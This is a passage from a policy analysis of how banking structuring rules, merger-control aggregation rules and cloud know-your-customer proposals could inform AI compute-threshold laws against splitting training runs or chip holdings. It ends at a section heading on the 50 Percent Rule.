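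Companies that own their data centres present a similar problem, because they have no outside provider to report them. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own customer, so that it could not avoid the rules by describing its training as internal use. The records would then be formally complete, but they would again depend on the company reporting on itself.

### Knowing that two customers are one

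Even with complete records, the procedure can add up only those jobs that are traceable to the same customer. The table shows the results for the five runs in four situations, using only the test on total operations.

| Who rents the chips | Do providers share reports? | Largest total for one customer | Inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, one provider | Not needed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
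| One customer, five providers | Yes | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| One customer, five providers | No | 3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Five companies with one hidden owner, five providers | Yes | 3 × 10²⁵ | No |

In the last case, every provider may have identified its customer correctly. The five companies exist, their documents are valid, and each has bought 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To add the runs together, the regulator would have to know who owns the companies, which takes evidence beyond a customer's name and address.

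It is not clear that cloud providers reliably identify their customers. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to collect identity details such as names, billing addresses and card data. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) found that US providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI compute. Both may be right, since a provider can record the name on a credit card without confirming who is using it. A valid means of payment is enough for billing, but a regulator adding up training runs needs to know whether two cards belong to the same person.

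### Privacy and commercial secrets

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify large customers, keep records and report customers that match a high-risk profile. They borrowed the idea from banking's long-established "know your customer" rules and noted that Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI. The trigger would be total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill. An H100 running for an hour at its rated speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 28 million H100-hours.

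A cloud provider's total based on chips' rated speed is an upper limit, because chips rarely reach that speed. A developer whose chips ran at half that speed would correctly report half the provider's figure under the EU's method. A regulator comparing the two figures has to allow for this difference before accusing a developer of leaving out a run.

Heim and colleagues extended the proposal so that providers would also check what customers report and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They argue that this can respect privacy because providers can estimate how much compute a job used, and whether it was probably training, from billing records and basic technical data that they mostly already have. Finding out what data a customer trained on would require access to the customer's code and data, or secure hardware that still needs development.

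Totals can be sensitive too. A rival who learned that a developer had bought 28 million H100-hours since the spring could guess how large its next model would be and roughly when to expect it. Several of the biggest providers also build AI models or have close partnerships with companies that do, so if providers shared reports with one another, some customers' totals would reach their competitors. Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law. Sending the reports to a regulator avoids much of the problem, and Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names. But each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, or the regulator could not add up its compute across them.

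Looking for pieces of a run also extends reporting to many more customers. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition, partly because they would apply only to customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A job of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours at rated speed, which costs around a million dollars at a few dollars an hour. The regulator will miss the pieces if it receives reports only on the largest jobs, but reports on every job above 10²⁴ operations would cover many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. A reasonable compromise would be to send the regulator only an identifier, a date and a total for the smaller jobs, and to require more detail once the sum crosses the legal threshold.

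The United States began building part of such a system and then stopped. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to report foreign customers' largest training runs and verify those customers' identities. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers. If the rules covered only foreign customers and two of the five accounts were American, the other three runs would total only 9 × 10²⁵, below the Order's reporting threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the Order a year later. A US rule alone would still have left customers free to rent from providers elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues considered adoption by several countries essential to stop AI work from moving to places with weaker oversight.

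## Currency reports and the offence of structuring

US banking law has both kinds of rule against splitting. An aggregation rule requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions each day, and an anti-avoidance clause makes it a crime to split transactions so that the bank doesn't report them. Both have been in force since the 1980s, so there is evidence of how they work.

### The daily total

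Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. Under the Act's regulations, a bank must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it suspects the customer of wrongdoing. Investigators can consult the reports in criminal and tax cases.

Under *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the bank must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It combines transactions from all its US branches but totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. The aggregation rule began as an instruction on the report form, and the Treasury moved it into the regulations in 1987, according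 to a notice from FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

The bank has to add transactions together only if it knows they are connected. If a customer sends three employees to three branches, the bank may not realise that all the cash is for one person. The equivalent rule for casinos, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a casino as knowing whatever any of its employees learns on the job, including from its books and records, even if the information never reaches a manager.

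Companies with the same owner are a harder case. In 2001 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, ruled on someone who owned three incorporated businesses and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. After banks asked about other situations, FinCEN (2012) issued broader guidance. A bank generally treats separately incorporated businesses as separate persons, even if they share an owner, unless it has reason to think they do not operate independently.

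### The crime of splitting

A customer can get around the daily total by splitting a transaction across days or banks. In 1986 Congress responded by making this splitting a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, to attempt it, or to help someone else do it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

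Structuring has no minimum amount, and the transactions need not fall within a set period. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explain that the offence covers transactions at one or more institutions, on one or more days, even if the cash never exceeds $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

Suppose a shop owner has $12,000 in cash and pays it in as three deposits of $4,000.

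| Where and when | Does a bank report it? | Is it an offence? |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, one day | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person | Only if the owner split the cash to evade the report |
| One bank, three days | No | Only if the owner split the cash to evade the report |
| Three banks, one day | No | Only if the owner split the cash to evade the report |

The last column is the same throughout because the offence depends on why the owner split the cash. An owner who takes in $4,000 a day and banks it every evening has done nothing wrong. If another owner has $12,000 in a safe and deposits $4,000 a day for three days so that the bank won't report it, that is a crime, even though the bank records are identical.

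### Ratzlaf v. United States

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque (a cheque drawn on a bank's own funds) without reporting it. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to the local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

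A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted knowing about the banks' duty to report and splitting the cash to avoid it, but argued that he could not be guilty unless he also knew that splitting was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (January 1994). At the time, the penalties applied to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required knowledge that structuring was illegal.

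Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that structuring is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must know it is illegal. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or might be hiding money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that people often lawfully arrange their affairs around a threshold. Many Americans make one gift on 31 December and another the next day, so that each falls within a different year's tax-free allowance.

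Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought that a person who knows about the reports and sets out to avoid them can hardly claim to be innocent. He expected the ruling to make most structuring cases difficult or impossible to prosecute. The majority replied that a jury could infer knowledge of the law from what the defendant did.

Congress took Blackmun's side in September 1994 by giving the structuring offence its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty today if she knew about the bank's duty to report and kept her deposits small to avoid a report, even if she had paid all her taxes.

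### What prosecutors must prove now

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service, sets out the current test for structuring in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The government must prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. It does not have to prove that the money came from a crime or that the person knew structuring was illegal.

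It is hard to tell whether someone makes small deposits to avoid reports or for some other reason. An owner who keeps her deposits small because she fears that reports will attract burglars meets the test, since she is still trying to stop the bank from reporting. An owner who does so because her insurance does not cover larger amounts of cash may not meet it, even if she deposits the same sums on the same days.

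Banks supply much of the evidence through a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report. A bank must file one if transactions come to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a currency report. Unlike currency reports, which add up only a single day's cash, these reports can cover deposits on different days. Task forces reviewing bank reports started most of the structuring investigations that TIGTA later examined.

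TIGTA could check how investigators had justified seizing money in 235 cases. In 209 of them, investigators listed cash transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 203 they listed transactions on consecutive days. In 93, they also had interviews with bank staff, such as one with a teller who remembered a customer trying to take back some of the cash once the total exceeded $10,000. An interview like that is much better evidence than the amounts alone, because it shows the customer changing the transaction in response to the rule. In 68 cases, however, the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to do.

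### The cost of punishing purpose

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the government can also take structured money without a conviction, through civil forfeiture. Investigators need only show a judge probable cause to seize the money, though the government must then show that a violation is more likely than not in order to keep it.

TIGTA reviewed how the IRS had used this power. It drew a stratified random sample of 306 from 431 investigations closed in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, all involving civil seizures based mainly on structuring. It dropped five that did not fit, and could not establish the source of the money in 23 others. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91 per cent, it found no evidence that the money came from or was involved in any crime other than structuring. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants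 and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the owners forfeited a total of $17.1 million.

Many of the owners may still have been guilty of structuring, despite the 91 per cent figure. In 141 of the 229 investigations for which TIGTA had interview records, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. Some owners may also have committed other offences. TIGTA found no sign that the IRS had looked for tax crimes in most of the 231 cases, and thought that many of the deposit patterns might indicate tax avoidance. But the IRS ran its seizure programme to disrupt criminal enterprises, and this evidence suggests that it was mostly taking money from ordinary businesses.

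Investigators used an interview with the owner to justify the seizure in only six of the 235 cases, so judges usually approved seizures without hearing the owner's explanation. In 54 of the 229 investigations with interview records, the owner later gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance limit or the need to withdraw cash to buy stock. In 43 of those 54, TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

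Similar cases had very different outcomes. A car dealership that said it routinely deposited less than $10,000 got back none of the roughly $262,000 the government seized. A gun dealer investigated by the same field office got back $450,000 of $500,000, despite evidence that he had structured deposits to avoid an audit. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late. Agencies that took part in an investigation could apply for up to 80 per cent of the proceeds, which gave them a financial reason to pursue easy cases.

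In a letter quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the IRS correctly answered that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. It could therefore seize lawful earnings without exceeding its powers. But it had already changed its policy in October 2014, when it stopped seizing lawful earnings for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

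Some members of Congress wanted a limit that the IRS could not reverse on its own, and Money Laundering News (2017) reported the reintroduction of a bill to impose one. The limit became law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if there is probable cause to believe that it came from an illegal source, or that the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. The IRS must also try to notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the section that defines the offence, which Congress last amended in 2004, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

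### Changes since 2025

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators told banks that transactions close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must have some reason to suspect evasion. The guidance did not change the law, but it discourages banks from relying on the pattern investigators had used in most of the cases TIGTA reviewed. This should spare some innocent customers from being reported, although investigators may receive fewer reports of real structuring.

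The $10,000 threshold is decades old, and inflation has brought more ordinary transactions above it. A compute threshold fixed in FLOP/s would similarly cover more ordinary hardware as that hardware became faster. In June 2026, lawmakers including Representative Warren Davidson asked FinCEN to raise the thresholds for both kinds of report (Orrick, 2026). In July, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's chief on the issue because the agency's proposed reform of anti-money-laundering rules did not include an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the Treasury was working on increases that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

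FinCEN has lowered the threshold in one region. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order covering businesses such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico. Until 1 March 2027, they must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, as well as the larger ones they already report. Someone with $12,000 could stay under the national threshold by making two transactions on different days, but would need at least 13 to keep each below $1,000. FinCEN evidently expects some people to try this, because it encourages businesses to report transactions that look split to avoid the lower threshold.

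### Linked transactions

European Union law adds linked transactions together even if they occur on different days, and it does not require proof of the customer's purpose. Under Directive (EU) 2015/849, a bank must check the identity of an occasional customer who makes a transaction of €15,000 or more, whether in one operation or in several that "appear to be linked". Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will lower the general threshold to €10,000 from July 2027 and keep the rule on linked transactions. These rules require identity checks, but a law could add transactions in the same way to decide who must file a report.

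If a customer exchanges €5,000 for pounds on each of three days to pay the same bill, the bank can add the three exchanges together because they serve one payment. It does not have to find out why the customer made them separately. But "appear to be linked" leaves a lot to judgement, so two banks could treat the same customer differently. A narrower US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), requires a trader who receives cash in instalments for one transaction, or for related ones, to consider the payments together when deciding what to report.

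People carrying cash across the US border must report it if they move more than $10,000 in one calendar day, according to *Part 1010*, BankersOnline's copy of the regulations. The same threshold applies to cash moved over several days if the person spread it out to evade the report. Proof of that purpose therefore extends the period over which amounts are added together. A compute law could do the same, adding up purchases over a quarter in ordinary cases and over several years if the buyer spaced them out to avoid declaring them.

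### Who would add up compute, and over what period

Banks can add up cash because depositors have to go through them. Cloud providers can add up rented compute in a similar way but, like banks, they can't see what a customer does with other providers. A company that owns its chips has no such intermediary, so the law would have to require it to calculate its own total, which an authority could then compare with sales records.

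A compute law would benefit from the casino rule, which treats a business as knowing whatever its employees learn at work. A company with 40 small sites could then not excuse a missing declaration by claiming that head office had never added up their compute. This would be fairer than it sounds, because a business that pays for chips, electricity and staff at 40 sites has the figures somewhere in its accounts.

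A look-back period of one day keeps routine cash deposits out of the reports. A shop that banks $4,000 a day would reach $20,000 in a five-day week, so a weekly total would trigger a report every week on ordinary business. One day would be far too short for a training run that lasts months. An authority can measure capacity by counting the chips present on a given date, so it needs a look-back period mainly for purchases, and to catch companies that move or sell chips just before the count.

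### Proving why a company built small sites

The company in the earlier example has 16 H100s at each of 40 sites. Here, the law requires declarations only for sites with more than 16 and relies on an anti-avoidance clause to deal with splitting.

Site sizes would be weaker evidence of structuring than deposit sizes are. Repeated deposits of $9,500 are suspicious because a shop's takings do not naturally come to that amount. But H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so a company that put two servers in each office would have exactly 16 chips per site even if it had never heard of the threshold. Investigators who relied on this pattern would probably accuse many innocent companies, as the IRS did when it relied on deposit patterns.

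A change in the company's behaviour would be better evidence. It might have built sites of 64 chips until the law took effect and sites of 16 afterwards, or cancelled an order for a third server when the supplier mentioned the duty to declare. It might also have paid much more for 40 separate sites than for one, with no customers or staff near most of them. Unlike a shopkeeper depositing cash, a large company usually records its reasons for such decisions in board papers, budgets and emails. But its lawyers can make sure that those records include other reasons, such as resilience and cheap electricity. Prosecutors could usually show easily that a large company knew about the threshold, so most disputes would be about whether its purpose was to avoid declaring.

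The company would often have more than one purpose. It might want sites near its customers and also be glad to avoid the paperwork. A compute law should therefore specify whether avoidance has to be the only purpose, the main one, or just one of several. Requiring it to be the only purpose would let almost any company escape by pointing to a genuine business reason, while accepting it as one of several could catch a company that would have built the same sites anyway.

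The consequences of a finding of avoidance matter at least as much. The forfeiture cases did so much damage because the government took people's money before asking them to explain. A compute authority could begin by asking the company to explain the arrangement. If the explanation was not convincing, the authority could disregard the split and require one declaration for all 640 chips, as US merger law does when companies arrange a deal to avoid a filing. An honest company that failed to convince the authority would then have to file the declaration but would keep its hardware. The law could reserve fines and seizure for companies that lied to the authority or split their chips to hide prohibited training. Similarly, the 2019 limits on the IRS require a link to some other wrongdoing before it can seize money.

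If the law also added up all of a company's sites, the authority would need to prove purpose mainly when the company had put the sites in other companies' names.

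## Merger control: counting a group as one and looking back in time

Merger control requires companies to notify a competition authority before they complete a large merger or purchase, so that the authority can stop a deal that would harm competition. Companies could avoid this duty by buying through several subsidiaries or by splitting one purchase into smaller ones. Merger law therefore counts a corporate group as a single buyer or seller, and adds some earlier deals to later ones.

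In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the buyer and seller in a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then to wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. According to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), the minimum value of a notifiable deal rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) explains that a higher threshold of $535.5 million applies to certain deals involving smaller parties. The FTC must revise these figures every year in line with gross national product, so inflation does not gradually bring small deals into the system. Inflation has had that effect on the $10,000 threshold for cash.

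### The ultimate parent entity

FTC rules treat an ultimate parent entity and everything it controls as one "person". The ultimate parent is the company, individual or other body that no other entity controls. A buyer therefore gains nothing by dividing a purchase among its subsidiaries.

An entity controls a corporation if it holds at least half the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half the directors. It controls a partnership or other unincorporated business if it has a right to at least half the profits, or to at least half the assets when the business closes. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) removed another test for unincorporated businesses, the right to appoint their managers. A compute law would do better to include this test, because whoever manages a partnership decides how to use its chips, even if most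 of the profits go to someone else.

Suppose a parent owns all of one company, 75 per cent of a second, 50 per cent of a third and 30 per cent of a fourth, and each of the four has 16 H100s. Under the FTC's tests, the parent's total is 48, because the fourth company's chips don't count unless the parent also has the right to appoint half its directors. Sanctions law uses percentage tests with a similar weakness.

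Adding layers of companies does not reduce control. In one of the FTC's examples, an investor has a right to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership has a right to a third of the profits of a joint venture. The investor receives only a third of the venture's profits (½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓). But because the investor controls both partnerships, the rules attribute their entire two-thirds share to the investor, so the investor controls the venture.

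The rules also define "holding" shares as owning them beneficially, regardless of whose name is on the register. If a stockbroker keeps shares in its own name for a client, the client holds them. As an exception for governments, a foreign state is not an "entity", so two corporations that the same state controls count as separate persons.

### Adding earlier purchases to later ones

Section 801.13 of the rules, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, sets different methods for aggregating shares and assets.

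A buyer of shares counts all the shares it will hold in the company after the purchase, however long ago it bought the earlier ones. A buyer that already has $130 million of shares and wants another $5 million will hold $135 million, so it must normally notify the agencies before buying more. The earlier shares count at their present value, not the price the buyer paid.

When a company agrees to buy assets such as factories or equipment, the parties must also count assets it bought from the same seller in the previous 180 days. Suppose a company buys $80 million of assets and later agrees to buy another $80 million from the same seller. If the second agreement comes 90 days after the first purchase, the total is $160 million and the parties must file. If it comes after 200 days, they count only the second $80 million. They can also leave out the earlier assets if they have already filed for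 them, or if the buyer has since sold them to an unrelated company.

One type of split avoids this aggregation because, according to an FTC overview, parties never add in a controlling stake that the buyer acquired earlier from the same seller. Once the buyer controls a company, that company is no longer part of the seller's group, so the count for the next purchase starts from zero. The FTC (2010) gives the example of an owner of 20 hardware stores, each a separate corporation, who sells them in five contracts of $12 million on five successive days. At the original threshold of $50 million, no single contract required a filing, although a single sale of all 20 stores for $60 million would have.

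### Devices for avoidance

Rule 801.90, an anti-avoidance clause, covers the hardware stores. If parties use a transaction or other device "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. They would treat the five contracts as one sale for $60 million.

In a comment on the rule, FTC staff proposed testing whether a deal's structure is an avoidance device by asking whether the benefit that motivated it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. They rejected some lawyers' argument that a structure with a legitimate purpose cannot be an avoidance device. If companies choose a structure to save tax, and would save the same tax after filing, the structure is not an avoidance device even if it removes the need to file.

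This test could help with the mixed purposes that make structuring hard to prove. A company with 16 H100s in each of 40 offices gets fast local service whether or not it declares them, so that benefit does not depend on avoiding a declaration. If the company gains only freedom from inspections by using 40 sites, its whole benefit comes from not declaring.

The rule applies only if the substance of the deal is itself notifiable. The FTC staff give the example of an investor who deliberately buys just under the threshold to escape review. The investor has not broken the rule, because the small purchase does not conceal a larger one. A similar clause in a compute law would not apply to a company that bought 16 H100s instead of 20 to avoid the paperwork, provided it really had only 16.

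The same limit matters in a current dispute over Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes a March 2026 letter in which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia might have broken Rule 801.90. Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company, apparently without filing. The letter is only an allegation, and even if the agencies proved that Nvidia wanted to avoid review, they would still have to show that the licence and job offers amounted to a notifiable acquisition. If a compute law counted only the chips a company had bought, the company could similarly avoid it by renting chips instead.

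The FTC has become less willing to promise that particular structures are safe. According to an FTC notice, its staff withdrew their 2003 advice that special dividends, which are one-off payments to a company's shareholders, could never be avoidance devices. A compute authority should also be cautious about publishing a list of permanently safe arrangements, because companies could use it to design a split that avoids declaration.

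### Group turnover and the two-year rule in the EU

The European Union decides which deals must be notified based mainly on the companies' turnover (annual sales) rather than the price of the deal. Under the main test in *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the companies involved must have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have turnover above €250 million in the EU. Deals that fail this test may still have to be notified under a second set of lower thresholds, which require sales in at least three member states. A deal meets neither test if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state.

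Article 5 of the regulation adds up the turnover of the whole group, which includes the company in the deal, its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries. A company counts as a parent if it owns more than half of another company's capital, holds more than half the votes, can appoint more than half the board, or has the right to manage the company's affairs. The right to manage is enough even if the parent owns no shares. Sales within the group are excluded to avoid double counting.

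When a company sells only part of its business, Article 5 counts only that part's turnover on the seller's side. Without a further rule, the seller could keep each part below the threshold by selling the business in stages. Article 5 therefore treats two or more such sales between the same parties within two years as a single deal made on the date of the last sale. The Commission does not have to prove why the parties split the deal.

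For example, a large manufacturer buys a division with EU turnover of €150 million in March 2025, and another of the same size from the same seller in November 2026. Assume the manufacturer's own turnover is high enough and the lower thresholds do not apply. The first purchase is below the €250 million test, so the manufacturer need not notify the Commission. The second comes 20 months later, so the turnover of the two divisions counts together as €300 million, and the manufacturer must notify both purchases as one deal. If it had delayed the second purchase until May 2027, it would not have had to notify either.

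By November 2026, however, the manufacturer has owned the first division for 20 months. It presumably broke no law by completing that purchase, because the combined deal did not yet exist. If the Commission finds that the whole deal harms competition, it can order the manufacturer to sell what it has bought, but separating a division after that long is harder than blocking the purchase would have been.

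The regulation's preamble also calls for treating closely connected transactions as one deal if they are linked by condition or form a series of share purchases within a reasonably short time. The EU courts ask whether the parties would have entered into each transaction without the others. If a buyer would not take a factory without its patents, or the patents without the factory, the two contracts form one deal even if the parties signed them separately. An authority could apply the same test to compute by asking whether a company would have bought any one set of chips without the rest. A chain of shops might well buy a server for one shop alone, but a developer has little use for one small piece of a training system.

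### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

In July 2015, the Japanese company Toshiba revealed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its finances, it decided to sell its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems and needed to record the proceeds by the end of its financial year on 31 March 2016. When it was negotiating with Canon in late February, it had too little time left to notify the competition authorities and wait for their approval.

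According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2019), the two companies instead had lawyers set up a company called MS Holding on 8 March 2016, with capital of about $300. They approved its founding documents and helped choose and brief the three people who would run it. A week later, Toshiba replaced Medical Systems' ordinary shares with 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to acquire a total of nearly 135 million new shares.

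On 17 March, MS Holding bought the 20 voting shares for about $900. The same day, Canon agreed to pay about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. Formally, MS Holding now controlled Medical Systems, and neither purchase on its own required a US filing. But Canon could not get its money back even if a competition authority blocked it from exercising the options. Canon obtained the approvals it needed and exercised the options in December 2016 for about one dollar. Medical Systems then bought out MS Holding at a fixed price.

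The Department of Justice argued that Canon had owned Medical Systems since March. It relied on Rule 801.90 to disregard the form of the deal, and then looked for the signs of beneficial ownership: who gains or loses as the company's value changes, who decides how the shares vote, and who can dispose of them. MS Holding could neither gain nor lose much, because it would receive a fixed price however the business performed. The Department argued that an independent owner with no reason to care about the company's long-term health would have taken out as much money as it could, but MS Holding paid itself only a small part of the profits in dividends and did not try to sell any assets.

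The Department asked for at least $6.36 million from each company. Each settled for $2.5 million and agreed to run a compliance programme and accept inspections (FTC, 2019), so no US court tried the allegations. FTC staff conceded that Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may have been legitimate, but Toshiba got its money in time only because the companies delayed the filing. The staff also wrote that this was the first penalty case under the rule in a number of years. Such cases may be rare because the rule deters most attempts or because the agencies miss them.

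Canon notified the European Commission of the deal in August 2016, and the Commission approved it in September. In *Case M.8179* (2019), the Commission still imposed two fines totalling €28 million, one for failing to notify in time and the other for carrying out the deal before approval. Canon appealed, arguing that it had not gained control of Medical Systems until after the approval.

The General Court of the European Union rejected Canon's appeal in May 2022 (*The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon*, 2022). It distinguished completing a deal, which requires a lasting change of control, from starting to carry it out. A company starts to carry out a deal when it takes a step that contributes to the change of control, even before it has control. Canon's purchase in March was such a step. Without it, Toshiba could not have given up the subsidiary and kept the money by the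 end of the month, and from then on Canon alone could decide who would ultimately own the business.

Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues conclude in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* (2022) that companies may not use such a structure in the EU unless the Commission expressly exempts them from the duty to wait. The regulation lets companies ask for an exemption, and the Commission must consider the harm that waiting would cause them.

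The US agencies had to argue that the companies wanted to avoid the filing and that Canon already owned the business in substance. The EU Commission only had to show that the two steps formed one deal and that Canon had taken the first step too early.

The US settlement came to only about 0.08 per cent of the deal's price, and the EU fine to about 0.5 per cent. EU fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's turnover (Malay Mail, 2022). A compute law would need a similar maximum, calculated on the whole group's turnover, because a company like MS Holding could pay almost nothing itself.

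### A look-back period for chips

Merger law's look-back periods would need changes to work for chip purchases. Suppose the law requires a declaration above 16 H100s, and a company places five orders of 16, each 181 days after the last. The table shows the largest total that would count under each of the three merger rules.

| Rule, applied to chips | Five orders from one seller | Five orders from five sellers |
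|---|---|---|
| Purchases from the same seller within 180 days (US rule for assets) | 16 | 16 |
| Purchases from the same seller within two years (EU rule) | 80 | 16 |
| Everything the buyer holds after each order (US rule for shares) | 80 | 80 |

The rules for assets and EU turnover count together only deals between the same two parties, because competition authorities care which businesses are combining. A compute authority has no such reason to care who sold the chips, so it should add up a buyer's purchases from every seller. The US rule for shares is the best model, because it has no period for a buyer to wait out. It would require the company to declare at its second order, when its total reached 32.

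A look-back period would still be useful if the company transferred its chips to another company. Under the US rule for assets, assets bought earlier no longer count once the buyer has sold them to an unrelated company. A compute law could adopt this exception for genuine sales only. If the first buyer had already paid for the use of the chips and could take them back for a dollar, the new owner would be in the same position as MS Holding. To judge whether a sale was genuine, the authority could ask who would lose money if the chips fell in value and who decides how they are used.

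Joint ventures also need a rule. If two companies each own half of a venture with 24 H100s, the US control test places the whole venture in both groups, so each would count 24. When companies in a merger jointly control another business, the EU regulation divides that business's outside sales equally between them. Dividing the chips this way would give each owner 12, and neither would have to declare. Counting all 24 for both owners is therefore safer when applying a threshold, but the authority must count the venture only once in a national total.

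### One filer, before the purchase

Under the HSR rules, the ultimate parent must file the notification itself or authorise one company in its group to do so, according to an FTC page on filing. A compute law could copy this almost unchanged. The person who controls all 25 companies in the earlier example would be responsible for one declaration covering them all. No company in the group could say it had expected another to file, and the authority would know whom to penalise if the figure was wrong.

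Advance notice matters because, as the FTC staff point out, Toshiba had already given up the business when the agencies learned of the sale. If they had objected, they would have had no effective way to undo it. Chips are also easier to track before delivery, while the supplier still has them in one place. The law could require a buyer to give notice before any purchase that would take its group above the threshold, and forbid the supplier to ship until the buyer showed a receipt for that notice. It should add a waiting period only if the authority can refuse the purchase or attach conditions.

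Large cloud companies buy chips constantly, so requiring a notice for every order would overwhelm the authority with filings. The HSR rules avoid this problem for share purchases by setting rising thresholds. A buyer that has filed at one threshold generally need not file again until it reaches the next. A compute law could similarly require a new notice each time a group's total compute doubled.

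The EU's broad view of early steps would be harder to apply to compute thresholds. A developer that leases land or reserves electricity has arguably begun to build a data centre, but may never order the chips. The law would have to specify a later step, such as an irrevocable payment or the first delivery.

### Accounts and counterparties

Merger authorities usually deal with established companies. In the EU, companies take their turnover from the latest year for which they have audited accounts, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). A chip owner may be a new company, a private individual or a research group with no audited accounts. Even a large company's accounts normally give only the monetary value of its equipment, and an authority cannot work out from that how many H100-equivalents the company has. The law would have to require a separate inventory of chips, and someone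 independent would have to check it.

A merger also has a counterparty, another company that knows about the deal and may be liable for hiding it. Toshiba had to pay as much as Canon in the US settlement. A chip maker or distributor can be the counterparty when it sells new chips, but a buyer in the second-hand market may deal with a seller who keeps no records. A company that moves its own chips from one hall to 40 small sites has no counterparty.

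A compute authority could not rely on merger filings to detect purchases of new chips, because the HSR rules exempt purchases of new goods unless they are part of buying a whole operating business. A company that bought a working data centre might have to report the purchase, while one that ordered the same number of new chips from a manufacturer would not.

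## Ownership chains and beneficial control

Merger authorities can usually rely on a corporate group to identify its own ultimate parent, but sanctions officials cannot, because a sanctioned person has good reason to act through companies with other names. Sanctions and export-control agencies have therefore written tests that a bank or exporter can apply from outside the company, using what it can learn about the company's owners.

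### The 50 Percent Rule

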